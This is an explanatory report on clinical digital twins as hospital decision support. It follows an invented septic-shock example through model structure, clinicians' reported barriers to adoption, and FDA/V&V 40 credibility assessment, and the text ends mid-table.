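# Clinical digital twins as predictive decision support in hospitals: regulation, ethics and validation

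## What a clinical digital twin is and how it advises a clinician

A clinical digital twin is a computer model of one patient. It takes in the patient's data as they arrive and predicts what will happen next, or what would happen under a different treatment. Clinicians weigh those predictions when they decide on care. In a hospital, a digital twin is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care.

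The idea of a digital twin comes from engineering. In a 2002 talk at the University of Michigan, Michael Grieves described a physical system paired with a virtual copy, with information flowing both ways between them. The name "digital twin" came from NASA around 2010, for simulations meant to mirror the life of an individual flying vehicle. Aerospace engineers went on to use such models to decide when an airframe or engine needed maintenance.

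Much recent health research takes its definition of a digital twin from a US expert committee's report, the National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024). It defines a digital twin as a model that mimics the structure and behaviour of a real system, updates with data from that system, makes predictions and informs decisions. The committee considered two-way interaction central, meaning that data flow from the system to the model and the system changes as a result. That change can be automatic on a wind farm, but in a hospital it nearly always depends on a clinician, who reads the prediction and decides whether to change the treatment.

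Not everyone accepts such a strict definition. Several experts told the same committee that the term has no agreed meaning, and Drummond and Gonsard (2024), in *Definitions and Characteristics of Patient Digital Twins Being Developed for Clinical Use*, found no consensus on what makes a digital twin of a patient. The European Commission's *Virtual human twins* page describes a digital representation of a human health or disease state, at any level from cells to organ systems, and does not require it to keep updating. Liesbet Geris, who coordinates an EU-funded network for such models, says in heise online's *How the EU wants to use digital twins for healthcare* that medicine uses "a much broader definition" than industry, where twins depict objects in real time.

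A hospital cannot tell from the label "digital twin" whether a product updates. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) checked 149 studies, published between 2017 and 2024, that claimed to create or evaluate a digital twin of a human. Only 18 met the National Academies' criteria. The largest group, 56 studies, described a model fitted to a patient that neither updated nor supported any decision, and another 31 described a personal model that supported a decision once. Among the 18, one concerned sepsis and one intensive care. Only one model in the whole set acted on the patient without human involvement, by triggering a defibrillator.

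Here, "twin" means only a model that updates with data from the patient it represents. A model that runs once can still be useful, but its predictions do not update as the patient's condition changes.

### Neighbours of the twin

Hospitals already use plenty of predictive software. Intensive-care units, for example, calculate fixed risk scores such as APACHE II from a patient's age, chronic illness and a dozen physiological measurements taken in the first 24 hours of intensive care. The formula is the same for everybody and does not model how the patient changes from hour to hour. Generic simulators, such as those used to train anaesthetists, do model how heart rate and blood pressure respond to drugs, but for a typical patient rather than a particular one.

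A twin uses a simulator's dynamic model and repeatedly updates it to match one person. In practice the categories overlap, since a twin may contain both a risk model and a simulator. Vallée (2026), in *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support*, concludes that the evidence a system needs depends on the clinical claim people make from its output, whatever the system is called.

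The term "digital twin" also covers models of hospital operations. *Healthcare Digital Twins Across Scales* (Azamfirei, Bica and colleagues, 2026) notes that "ICU digital twin" can mean a model of one patient's physiology or a model of the unit's beds and staffing. *Realising the digital twin* (Burr, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency-department twin in which simulated patients queue for simulated staff and the software suggests moving a nurse or opening overflow space. A bad prediction from an operational twin lengthens a queue, but one from a patient twin can lead to the wrong intravenous drug dose, so the rest of this report discusses only patient twins.

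### A twin for septic shock

An invented example will serve throughout: a twin that advises an intensive-care team on patients with septic shock.

Sepsis is the body's dangerous reaction to an infection. In septic shock the blood vessels lose their tone and widen, blood pressure falls, and the organs no longer get enough blood. In *Ability of diastolic arterial pressure to better characterize the severity*, a study of 424 patients admitted with septic shock, 43% died in hospital.

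Staff watch the mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). It is roughly the upper blood pressure reading plus twice the lower one, divided by three, so 95 over 50 gives 65. The review *Sepsis* gives about 65 mmHg as the initial target. In the group of 424, the median pressure when drug treatment to raise it began was 66 mmHg, just above that target.

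One of two common ways to raise the pressure is to run fluid into a vein, 500 ml in the example, so that more blood returns to the heart and the heart pumps more out. This works only if the heart can use the extra volume. According to *The Implementation Gap in Early Septic Shock Resuscitation* (Kadir, Murphy and Shiber, 2026), fewer than half of patients with unstable circulation respond to fluid, and those who do not respond tend to do worse if they keep receiving it.

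The other way is to raise the dose of noradrenaline (norepinephrine in the US), a drug that runs continuously into a vein and tightens the blood vessels. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, a 2026 review, explains that the drug also squeezes blood out of the veins and back towards the heart. *Five things the intensivist cannot forget in the management of septic shock* lists fast abnormal heart rhythms and poor blood supply to the limbs and gut among its dangers.

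Trials have not settled the choice between fluid and noradrenaline. The CLOVERS trial compared a strategy of less fluid and earlier vessel-tightening drugs with a more generous fluid strategy, and found no significant difference in deaths. This could be because some patients do better with fluid and others with noradrenaline, so the effects cancel out in the average, or because the choice makes little difference to anyone. A twin for septic shock rests on the hope that the first explanation is right, but the trial alone does not favour it over the second.

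The twin in the example runs every 15 minutes on data from the bedside monitor, the drug pumps and the laboratory. It predicts whether the patient's mean arterial pressure will fall below 65 mmHg within the next hour, and it compares giving 500 ml of fluid with raising the noradrenaline dose. Nitschke, Brandl and colleagues (2026), in *Design for a Digital Twin in Clinical Patient Care*, give hours as a typical updating interval for intensive care and fractions of a second for surgery, but a prediction about the next hour needs updates more often than every few hours.

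### Inside the twin

Vallée describes a structure suited to twins that compare treatments. It starts from the patient's *hidden state*, the facts about the body that matter for the prediction but that no sensor measures directly. For septic shock, these would include how much blood is circulating, how constricted the blood vessels are, and how strongly the heart is pumping.

A *model of change*, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, εₜ), describes how the patient's hidden state s moves from one time step to the next, given the staff's action a (such as a bag of fluid or a new drug dose) and random variation ε that the model cannot account for. A *measurement link*, oₜ = g(sₜ, ηₜ), connects the state to the observations o from the monitor and laboratory, with η for measurement error. Blood pressure, for example, is roughly the flow out of the heart multiplied by the resistance of the blood vessels.

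The *updating rule* corrects the estimated state whenever new measurements come in. Suppose the model predicts at 14:00 that mean arterial pressure will be 70 mmHg at 14:15, with a standard deviation of 4. At 14:15 the monitor shows 65, with an error standard deviation of 3. A standard rule weights each figure by its precision. The monitor's weight is 16/(16 + 9), or 0.64, so the estimate moves 64% of the way from 70 to 65, to 66.8, with a smaller standard deviation of 2.4. The rule also revises the hidden quantities that could explain the lower pressure. If the rule gives the monitor too much or too little weight for its actual reliability, the estimates can drift from the patient's true state over time.

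Those hidden quantities are hard to estimate because different hidden states can fit the same measurements equally well. Low blood pressure, for example, can result from too little blood in circulation, which is treated with fluid, or from vessels that are too slack, which are treated with noradrenaline. The twin can distinguish the two only with other evidence, such as how the pressure responded to the last bag of fluid or, in a ventilated patient, how much it varies with each breath.

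Finally, the twin compares the options against a *goal*. In the example, the goal is to keep the pressure at or above 65 mmHg for the next hour. People choose this goal, and other choices are reasonable. Kadir and colleagues note that the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines, the main international guidance, suggest a target of 60 to 65 mmHg for patients aged 65 and over. A goal that also counted the harm of excess fluid or abnormal heart rhythms could reverse the ranking of the two treatments, even if the predictions stayed the same.

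Developers can build the model of change in several ways. A mechanistic model uses equations from physiology, such as the relation between flow, resistance and pressure. A machine-learning model finds patterns in the records of past patients and needs no theory of the circulation. A hybrid combines the two. In a heart example from Burr and colleagues, equations for fluid flow simulate blood moving through the patient's own heart, while a learned model predicts rhythm disturbances from the electrocardiogram. Of the 149 studies that Tudor and colleagues reviewed, 64 used empirical models, which learn from data, 47 used mechanistic models and 38 used hybrids. Mechanistic models are more likely to hold for treatments that past patients seldom received, provided their equations are right. Learned models often fit routine care more closely, but their predictions also reflect the habits of the clinicians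 whose records they learned from.

### Forecasts and what-if predictions

A clinical digital twin gives clinicians two kinds of prediction. A *forecast* predicts what will happen to the patient under usual care. A *what-if prediction* estimates what would happen under a named treatment, whether or not the patient gets it.

For example, a twin might forecast a 30% chance that the patient's blood pressure will fall below 65 mmHg within the hour. It might also make what-if predictions, such as a 40% chance if the patient receives 500 ml of fluid and the noradrenaline dose stays the same, and a 10% chance if staff raise the noradrenaline and give no fluid.

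The predicted outcome with fluid is worse than the forecast because the forecast comes from records in which nurses and doctors were already reacting to falling pressures, often by turning up the noradrenaline. Its 30% reflects the mix of treatments that staff usually give. A clinician who read it as the risk of doing nothing would be wrong, possibly by a wide margin, because staff seldom did nothing for the patients in the records.

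A good forecast is therefore weak evidence for a good what-if prediction. Azamfirei and colleagues warn that a model built to forecast deterioration does not automatically give reliable estimates for alternative treatments, and that developers seldom state the causal assumptions behind such estimates. The estimates are also hard to check, because the patient either gets the fluid or does not, and nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice.

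### Where things stand in late 2026

Regulators have allowed the sale of a handful of heart applications called digital twins. *Digital twins and simulations in transcatheter coronary and structural heart interventions* (Skalidis, Stalikas and colleagues, 2025) lists the main ones as of November 2025. In the table, "FDA-cleared" means that the US Food and Drug Administration allows the product's sale, and a CE mark means that the maker has declared that the product meets EU rules.

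| Use | Examples | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating from a CT scan whether a narrowed heart artery restricts blood flow | HeartFlow FFRCT | FDA-cleared, CE-marked |
| Making the same estimate from X-ray images of the arteries | CathWorks FFRangio, Medis QFR, vFFR | CE-marked |
| Planning the replacement of an aortic valve through a catheter | FEops TAVIguide, DASI Simulation and others | CE-marked |
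| Planning the closure of a pouch in the heart where clots can form | FEops HEARTguide | CE-marked |
| Trying out stents in a virtual copy of the artery | HeartFlow's FFRCT Planner, Siemens Healthineers | Research use |
| Planning the replacement of a mitral valve | Mimics Enlight, FEops | Research use |

Some of these tools have been tested in randomised trials, which puts them well ahead of anything in intensive care. But they work from images, typically a single CT scan, and help to plan or guide a procedure. HeartFlow's software builds a three-dimensional model of the arteries and calculates the blood flow through it in one to four hours. Skalidis and colleagues describe continuous refinement with live data, such as blood pressure, as a future step. By the narrower definition, most of these products are personal models for a single decision, and their trial results are little evidence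 of how well a model that revises its advice every quarter of an hour would work.

For conditions closer to septic shock, there are mainly research prototypes. CORDIS's *Digital twin for personalised inflammation monitoring* describes an EU-funded project that combines wearable sensors, AI and laboratory "organ-on-chip" devices to predict life-threatening inflammation. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, covers other predictive software for the same decisions, including programs that estimate whether a patient will respond to fluid or learn a whole treatment policy from past records. In one early study it covers, Leo Celi and colleagues used the first 24 hours of data from 3,014 intensive-care patients to predict how much fluid each would need on the second day, with an accuracy of 77.8%. This was a single forecast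 of what patients would receive and did not compare treatments, as a twin would. Across healthcare, Azamfirei and colleagues found 44 publications that fitted their looser criteria, but only ten were original studies, and few had tested a model on patients from another hospital.

In November 2026 Vall d'Hebron, a large hospital in Barcelona, announced that it would work with technology companies to develop virtual replicas of patients' organs and biological processes, with €11.7 million from the European Regional Development Fund. In Xinhua's *Spanish hospital to develop human digital twins to predict disease progression* (2026), the radiologist Manel Escobar said that the replicas would simulate how a patient's disease might progress and which treatment would suit that patient best, with cardiology and migraine among the uses. The data will come from medical images, clinical records and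 genomic information. Catalan News' *Barcelona hospital to create virtual patient replicas to predict disease progression* (2026) reports that the hospital expects the first models to be ready for clinical validation, in which their predictions are compared with real patients, by the end of 2029. The headline of Redacción Médica's *Vall d’Hebron sitúa a España a la vanguardia europea* (2026) likewise puts the start of multicentre trials three years away.

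Catalan News overstates the project's novelty by calling it the first of its kind in Europe. TWIN-X, a four-year project with a budget of about €15 million, had already started in June 2026 under a Munich university hospital, according to LSMU's *TWIN-X project launches with €15 million in EU funding*. It will test its models in cancer and heart care.

The same few parties are involved whenever a hospital uses a twin at the bedside. The manufacturer builds the twin and states what it is for. A regulator, such as the FDA, decides whether and on what terms the manufacturer may sell it. The hospital buys it, connects it to the monitors and pumps, and sets the rules for its use. The clinician sees the twin's figures of 30%, 40% and 10% and decides on treatment. The patient, who may be sedated and unaware that software is involved, receives the fluid or the noradrenaline. One organisation can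 have more than one of these roles. Vall d'Hebron is developing its replicas with industrial partners, so it may act as both manufacturer and hospital.

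## What clinicians, engineers and managers say stands in the way

Several research groups have asked health workers what would keep digital twins out of everyday care. Almost none of the workers had used one, so most of their answers are about a technology they had to imagine.

The main study, from Newcastle University, is *Workforce Perceptions of a Conceptual Hospital-at-Home Digital Twin* (Yahya, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). It is based on interviews with 26 UK health and care professionals between June and December 2025. Hospital-at-home staff treat acutely ill patients in their own homes and monitor them remotely. No digital twin exists yet for this service, so each participant first watched a four-minute video by the lead researcher about what one could do. Eight participants were nurses, six were pharmacists, and the others included two consultants, a paramedic and a GP. Sixteen had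 worked in hospital-at-home, most of them for five years or less.

The participants liked the idea of a digital twin, expecting it to warn them earlier when a patient got worse and to save visits by helping them send the right person the first time. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and social media, which they acknowledge may have attracted enthusiasts as well as people with bad experiences of technology. The obstacles participants raised deserve some weight because the group was mostly sympathetic.

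Yahya and colleagues organised the answers using NASSS (non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability), a framework that explains what happens to a health technology through seven factors: the illness, the technology, its value, the people who must adopt it, the organisation, the wider system, and how all of these adapt over time. They rated the illness, the technology, the organisation and the wider system as complex, meaning unpredictable and hard to break into parts. They rated only adoption by patients and carers as simple, based on what staff expect of patients.

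The obstacles reported in the Newcastle study include doubts about the technology's accuracy, fear of liability, extra work, and computer systems that cannot exchange data. Each of these also comes up in at least four of eight other interview, focus-group and survey studies, some about digital twins and some about other clinical AI.

### Trust and blame

The Newcastle participants would accept a twin as an aid to decisions but would not let it make them. They said that trust would take time to build, and that clinicians would still need to see the whole patient and use instinct gained from experience.

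One nurse also feared that if a device missed a patient's deterioration after the nurse had signed off its use, "I as a nurse or a registered practitioner would then be liable". The same could happen in intensive care if the septic shock twin put the chance of low blood pressure in the next hour at 10%, the nurse turned to a sicker patient, and the pressure collapsed ten minutes later. The law on such a case differs between countries, but the fear alone could stop staff from using the twin.

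Liver specialists expressed similar worries in a small online survey, reported in *Assessing the Impact of AI and Digital Twins on Clinical Decision-Making* (Myshkina, Casabianca and colleagues, 2025). Half of the 18 respondents were surgeons, and only 13 or 14 people answered the questions about concerns and legal risk. Ten of 14 worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. Of the 13 who answered the question about legal protection, one felt confident of it, six did not, and six were unsure. Respondents named lack of trust in the recommendations as a barrier more often than legal concerns or poor integration with hospital systems. With so few answers, one more respondent could shift any of these results by about seven percentage points. Two of 15 said they already used twins at work, which is rare among the people in these studies,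 but the published results do not report their views separately.

For *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 clinicians between November 2025 and February 2026. The questions covered AI decision support in general, which some participants had used and others were imagining. Seventeen feared software that presents wrong answers confidently. One surgeon said that a skipped examination or a hesitant voice usually reveals a junior doctor's mistake. Confident software gives no such sign, and a junior doctor may not feel able to question it.

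A cardiologist in the same study felt exposed either way, because a doctor who overrides the software and loses the patient will have to explain why, and a doctor who follows bad advice is still responsible. Many participants said that until the law was clear they would protect themselves by keeping to conventional practice, whatever the software recommended. A hospital could therefore pay for an accurate twin and see little change in treatment.

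### More data and more work

The septic shock twin updates every 15 minutes, so it produces 96 sets of predictions per patient per day, or 960 in a ten-bed unit. Someone must review them or decide which ones don't need review.

Newcastle participants feared that a twin would "open the floodgates" to partly irrelevant data that no one had time to read. They thought it would need a dedicated staff member and round-the-clock cover. Some saw this as a better use of people, but others objected that clinicians had not joined the profession to sit at a screen.

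Homecare staff in Sweden made a similar complaint. For *Exploring Professionals’ Perceptions of the Potential of Digital Twins in Homecare*, Saade, Nordin and Borg (2026) held four focus groups with 31 people from two municipalities between September and November 2023. Homecare there means help with washing, dressing, meals and housework, so the setting is very different from a hospital ward. None of the participants had used a twin. They hoped it would spare them pointless visits, such as to someone already in hospital, but they expected more administration if they had to watch for events and respond in real time. They also asked whether it would monitor staff as well as the people they cared for, and one man wanted to know how the researchers planned to negotiate this with the union. The main question was how participants would like a twin to help them, which is more likely to draw out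 hopes than objections.

In 14 interviews about a possible twin for breast cancer care in Germany, doctors likewise said that having more data must not add to the work of handling it. The fear of extra work may be exaggerated. Yahya and colleagues cite a study of remote monitoring in pregnancy that found no actual increase in staff workload, although remote monitoring is a simpler technology than a twin.

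AI decision support can also change the kind of work doctors do. For *Improving AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems and Their Integration Into Care*, Giebel (2025) interviewed 17 experts in Germany in the summer of 2023 about such systems, which include tools for predicting sepsis. A member of an ethics committee warned that if software handled the easy cases, doctors would be left with only hard ones and might need more breaks.

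### Systems that do not connect

A twin needs data from equipment that different companies built at different times. Newcastle participants felt strongly that health service computer systems were too poorly connected to provide it. One compared the problem to a dripping tap that ends with someone digging up the pipes in the street. Another had worked with rural patients who had no mobile signal or internet connection and could not use a remote service.

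An intensive-care unit depends far more on connections within the hospital than on rural coverage. The septic shock twin cannot compare fluid with noradrenaline unless the bedside monitor, the drug pumps and the laboratory all send it data it can read. A nurse at a public hospital in Jordan told Abu Assab and colleagues that some wards there still kept their records on paper, while clinicians in private hospitals described working electronic systems.

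### Faults that interviews miss

Staff can describe only the problems they know about. To test how much this matters, Xames, Topcu and colleagues (2025) compared interviews with the engineering literature in *Evaluating CFIR 2.0 in identifying digital twin implementation challenges in healthcare*. They studied a planned twin of doctors' workload at a US family medicine clinic, intended to help managers prevent burnout. Because the twin represents staff rather than patients, the study is better evidence about how clinics adopt twins than about trust in clinical predictions.

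The Virginia Tech team interviewed eight people: two engineers, two family doctors, two organisational psychologists and two implementation scientists, who study how new practices take hold in healthcare. The questions followed CFIR 2.0, the updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, which lists 39 factors that can help or hinder a new practice. These range from features of the practice itself to the people and organisations involved.

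Interviewees described 66 obstacles. Of these, 34 were already in the engineering literature, including privacy, high initial cost and data scattered across separate systems. The other 32 were new to that literature, and 15 of those were organisational. Interviewees spoke of leaders who wanted quick results, staff worn out by earlier changes, and incentives that conflicted with the project's goals.

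Xames and colleagues also counted 14 obstacles in the literature that no interviewee had raised, although their published list names only 12. Nearly all are technical, such as building an accurate model, keeping it connected to the real system, synchronising data from different sources, and coping when sensors fail.

In intensive care these faults could change a treatment. If the laboratory takes a blood sample at 14:00 and files the result at 14:40, a twin that treats the filing time as the sampling time will match the 14:00 result to the patient's blood pressure at 14:40. A faulty pressure sensor would do more direct damage, because the twin would adjust its estimate of the patient towards a false reading.

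Xames and colleagues attribute the omissions to the framework, which has no factor for the quality of the modelling, and suggest that health staff may assume someone has built the model well. Another possible explanation is that the twin was still a plan, so nobody at the clinic had yet had one of its sensors fail. Eight interviews at one site cannot show which explanation is right, but either is a reason for a hospital to inspect its sensors and data feeds as well as consult its staff.

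Published research on twins also has gaps. Burr and colleagues reviewed 29 papers, 23 selected from an initial 106 and six found by following citations. Three people coded the papers, and the team reduced 182 initial codes to 11 major themes covering ethical, legal and social issues and practical barriers.

Burr and colleagues compare the papers' promises with what health systems can do today. Authors proposed combining data from many sources without dealing with the differences between them, and promoted real-time monitoring without acknowledging the limits of hospital infrastructure. They also promised lower costs, but Burr and colleagues argue that savings would appear only after wide adoption, that the initial investment could be prohibitive, and that the benefits might go mainly to well-funded organisations. Many of the claimed benefits and risks remain speculative.

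The review's search favoured technical databases, which under-represent legal questions, and it covered only work that used the term "digital twin". But the data and infrastructure problems it reports match those the Newcastle participants described in their own workplaces, even though the two studies used quite different methods.

### What each role puts first

Concerns differ by profession. In Jordan, doctors talked most about accurate diagnosis, their own autonomy and legal responsibility. Pharmacists concentrated on doses and drug interactions, and one warned that software would miss herbal remedies patients do not mention. Allied health professionals, such as nutritionists, feared that hospitals would train the doctors and leave everyone else to learn the software at the bedside. The sample had eleven doctors but only three pharmacists and three allied health professionals, so these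 differences are suggestive at best.

A senior oncology nurse reported being unable to judge an algorithm but willing to trust one that the hospital had verified. An intensive-care nurse raised the problem of disagreeing with a doctor who was following the software's advice: "Nurses carry risk but not authority." This problem matters for the septic shock twin because a nurse may be the first to notice that its advice does not fit the patient. It also casts doubt on Xames and colleagues' decision to leave nurses out of their interviews on the grounds that family doctors, who work closely with nurses, could represent their views.

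Attitudes also varied with seniority and specialty. A second-year emergency doctor found the idea of AI advice reassuring, like having a silent supervisor. Senior doctors first wanted to see the software work on their own patients. Radiologists and cardiologists, who already work with patterns in images and traces, were more receptive than psychiatrists and GPs.

Many of the Jordanian clinicians also distinguished between software that raises an alert and software that recommends a treatment. One was comfortable with AI that flagged an abnormal heart trace but not with AI that chose a drug: "Flagging creates a conversation. Prescribing closes it." By that reasoning, clinicians would object less to the septic shock twin's forecast of falling blood pressure than to its comparison of fluid with noradrenaline, and the comparison is the main reason for having a twin.

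Developers and other technical experts saw the fit between software and hospital as the main issue. Those Giebel interviewed wanted to adapt systems to each site, and one developer described each of Germany's roughly 1,200 acute hospitals as a separate ecosystem. A doctors' representative instead wanted a standard system that works the same way everywhere. That would help doctors who change hospitals, but a model not adjusted to a hospital may perform worse on its patients.

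They disagreed about training too. One developer thought that only people who modify a system need it. Most other interviewees wanted training for users, and a developer warned that untrained staff would adopt whatever the software recommended. The Newcastle participants asked for continuing training, a named contact for technical problems and "champions" among the staff who would help their colleagues. Yahya and colleagues note that in earlier research on telecare, such champions often moved to new jobs and took their knowledge with them. Among the liver specialists, the burden of training was the smallest of the listed concerns.

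Clinicians and technical experts agreed more about what users need to know about a model. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands between August and November 2024. Most people in both groups wanted clinicians to be able to compare their patient with the patients in the training data. They also wanted specific warnings about when not to use the model. Performance figures had to be meaningful at the bedside, and the usual one, the area under the curve, often was not. It measures how well a model ranks patients who will have an event above those who will not, but does not measure whether a predicted risk of 30% is right. Of the 26 clinicians invited, eight took part, and several of those who declined cited lack of time.

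These studies record managers' views least. Abu Assab and colleagues excluded administrators without clinical duties. Xames and colleagues interviewed no managers, although managers would have been the ones to act on the workload twin's recommendations. The complaint about leaders who want quick results therefore comes from other people. The Newcastle study included two clinical directors and some participants who had a say in commissioning services, but it does not report their views separately.

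Only the Swedish focus groups included a sizeable number of managers (eight of the 31 participants), and these managers ran homecare rather than hospital wards. One hoped that a twin would show how many staff he needed at each time of day. Other participants wanted to test schedule changes before making them. Nobody in the published discussions worried about how often the twin's predictions would be wrong or who would answer for a bad one, which were the first concerns of clinicians elsewhere. Hospital managers might think differently, but these studies included few of them.

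### Proof, money and a place to start

People who work closely with twins have doubts about the evidence. Sonego and Stead (2025), in *Decider, overruler, or trusted companion?*, interviewed four specialists at length: a biomedical researcher, a heart surgeon, an expert in AI for heart imaging, and a GP who works on digital healthcare. One said that current simulations cannot reliably estimate outcomes such as survival, and that it is hard to know how much they influence clinicians' decisions. It is uncertain whether even three-dimensional models of organs improve decisions. Four people, three of them from cardiology, cannot represent the field, but they know the technology far better than most participants in the other studies.

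Clinicians elsewhere also wanted evidence. Participants in Newcastle asked for case studies and accounts from colleagues who had used a twin. The intensive-care doctor in Giebel's study called for randomised trials across several hospitals to test whether AI can detect sepsis and organ failure in advance. Colleagues' good experiences might persuade staff to try a twin, but they cannot show that patients do better with it.

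It is not settled who should pay for clinical digital twins. In the German breast cancer interviews, a healthcare industry representative thought that health insurers should pay but considered this unrealistic under current incentives. Several Newcastle participants expected a large investment to pay for itself through fewer admissions, but Yahya and colleagues rate the value to the health system as uncertain because no trial has taken place.

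Some of the Newcastle participants questioned whether acute care was the right place to start, and suggested long-term conditions or "relatively low risk standardized care pathways" instead. They named heart failure, chronic lung disease, influenza and pneumonia as conditions with clear clinical scenarios. Others proposed starting in care homes, or in the last day or two before a patient leaves hospital. One suggested running the twin alongside ordinary care at first. A developer in Germany described a similar test of about six months, in which the software runs in the background and staff compare its decisions with the doctors' own.

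A hospital that followed this advice would start with patients more stable than those in septic shock, where a wrong choice can do harm within the hour. It could start with a twin for patients recovering from pneumonia and learn how staff respond to alerts and whether the data arrive on time. It would learn much less about whether a twin can choose correctly between fluid and noradrenaline, because few of these patients would need either.

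## Stating what the twin is for and how much evidence that requires

The clinicians in the interview studies wanted proof that a twin works, but this can be proved only for a decision, group of patients, time horizon and set of treatments that have been written down first. Suppose the septic shock twin predicts blood pressure one hour ahead to within 4 mmHg in adults who have a pressure sensor in an artery. That may be good enough to help a nurse decide whom to check next, but it doesn't show how well the twin predicts six hours ahead, in children, or after a change of treatment.

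Researchers in critical care have often skipped this step. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed computer models of patients used to design and test devices that automatically adjust fluids, drugs or ventilation. Several groups had borrowed a model of how blood pressure responds to nitroprusside, a drug that lowers it, and altered the model to represent patients who were more or less sensitive to the drug. They rarely gave evidence that the altered model still behaved like a patient. Across the review, the rigour of the evidence had no clear link to what a model was used for. These models were used to test devices, not to advise clinicians, but some covered the same treatments as the septic shock twin.

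### Writing the context of use

The usual remedy is an engineering standard known as V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018). It sets out how to match the evidence for a medical device model to the risk of relying on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended the method in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). This guidance is for manufacturers and is not binding, but a hospital can ask a supplier the same questions.

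The manufacturer begins with a *question of interest*. Pras Pathmanathan, an FDA scientist, said in the FDA's 2024 webinar on the guidance that the question should be about the real world, not the model, and that "Is the device safe?" is too broad. When the software simulates a patient, the question may be about that patient. For the septic shock twin, it could be "Is this patient's mean arterial pressure likely to fall below 65 mmHg within the next hour under usual care?"

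The *context of use* then states what part the model plays in answering the question. It covers the type of model, its main inputs and where they come from, its outputs, and the other information people will use. A first version for the example might read:

> Every 15 minutes, a hybrid model of the circulation estimates the chance that an adult with septic shock in intensive care will have a mean arterial pressure that falls below 65 mmHg within an hour under usual care. It uses data from the bedside monitor, drug pumps and laboratory. Nurses and doctors use the estimate, together with the monitor, its alarms and their own examination, to decide which patients to reassess sooner. They do not use the estimate to choose a treatment.

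The last two sentences matter most for the evidence, because they limit how much depends on the model.

### From the context of use to the evidence

The next step is to rate the *model risk*, the possibility that the model's results lead to a wrong decision that harms someone. The rating combines two judgements.

*Model influence* is the weight the model carries relative to other information. In the FDA webinar, Pathmanathan put influence towards the lower end when a clinician is meant to use other sources as well, and rated it high when the software's output alone determines the therapy. *Decision consequence* is the severity and probability of the harm that could follow from a wrong answer to the question. It does not depend on how good the model is, so a model with an excellent record still has a high decision consequence if a mistake could kill.

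The same model can therefore need different amounts of evidence for different uses. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* describes a simulation of metal plates for broken ribs with two contexts of use. In one, the simulation is the only evidence for a design change. In the other, engineers also test the plates physically, and the decision rests mainly on those tests. *A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model* rates the risk of a model that helps choose the dose of a new tuberculosis treatment. The developers rated the model's influence low, because the dose would depend mainly on clinical studies, and the consequence of a wrong decision medium, because a slightly wrong dose might make treatment less effective. Together these gave a medium-low model risk.

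After assessing the risk, the manufacturer chooses the kinds of evidence to collect, such as software tests or comparisons with clinical data. For each kind, it lists the features that make the evidence more or less convincing, defines levels of rigour, and picks a target level to match the risk. Pathmanathan's slides (2024) give the example of the number of samples in a laboratory test, where the levels are one sample, several samples, and enough samples for a statistical analysis. A medium risk could justify testing several samples.

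Before testing, the manufacturer explains why the planned evidence should be enough, and the FDA recommends asking for its feedback at this point. After testing, the manufacturer judges whether the results are good enough and writes a report on the model's credibility.

The method does not set a score that a model must reach. Brent Craven, another FDA scientist at the webinar, said that the decision often comes down to a justification and is "somewhat subjective sometimes". Two competent teams could rate the same twin differently, and a manufacturer has an incentive to describe its product as a minor aid.

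### Verification, validation and uncertainty

The evidence has to cover three different ways in which a prediction can go wrong.

*Verification* checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and needs no patient data. One obvious error to check for is a mistake in units. If the pump reports noradrenaline in micrograms per minute and the twin reads the figure as micrograms per kilogram per minute, an 80 kg patient appears to be getting 80 times the real dose. Numerical error is less obvious. The computer advances the equations in small time steps, and if halving the step changes the predicted pressure from 67 to 64 mmHg, the step size alone can move a patient across the threshold.

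Checks of numerical error need to cover more than one patient. Galappaththige, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Credibility assessment of patient-specific computational modeling*, simulated electrical activity in models of 24 patients' hearts. At a medium level of detail, the numerical error in the timing of the electrical signal was 0.46 milliseconds per centimetre in one patient and below 0.14 in the other 23. A developer who had tested only one of those 23 would have thought that level of detail safe for everyone.

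*Validation* compares the twin's predicted pressures with those staff later measured, to judge whether the twin is good enough for its stated use. A twin can pass every software test and still fail validation because its equations leave out something about septic shock.

*Uncertainty quantification* estimates how far the predictions could be off because of what the developer does not know exactly. Galappaththige and colleagues say that a tool advising on individual patients should give the same recommendation across the range of error in each patient's own data. Suppose the twin can only narrow a patient's circulating blood volume to between 4.0 and 4.6 litres. If it recommends fluid at 4.0 litres and noradrenaline at 4.6, its advice for this patient is unreliable, and the screen should show no preference.

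Good results for a group can hide unreliable predictions for individual patients. Galappaththige and colleagues also varied the size of the altered tissue around the scars in their 24 heart models, within plausible measurement error. Across the group, pacing the heart close to a scar increased an indicator of dangerous rhythms in all of a million random combinations. But the indicator's value for an individual patient changed so much that they considered it unreliable for decisions about one person.

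Methods for estimating uncertainty are still immature. *Cardiovascular Digital Twins from Physics Based to Data Driven Approaches* (Lwele and Chikweto, 2026) compared eight types of heart and circulation model and rated none above moderate for estimating uncertainty.

### The septic shock twin, rated twice

The table applies the method to two uses of the same software. The ratings are judgements about an invented product.

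| | Forecast beside the monitor | Advice on fluid or noradrenaline |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this patient's pressure likely to fall below 65 mmHg within the hour under usual care? | Which is more likely to keep this patient's pressure at 65 mmHg or above for the next hour, 500 ml of fluid or more noradrenaline? |
| Other information | Monitor, alarms, examination, laboratory results | The same, but none of it directly compares the two treatments in this patient |
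| Model influence | Low | High |
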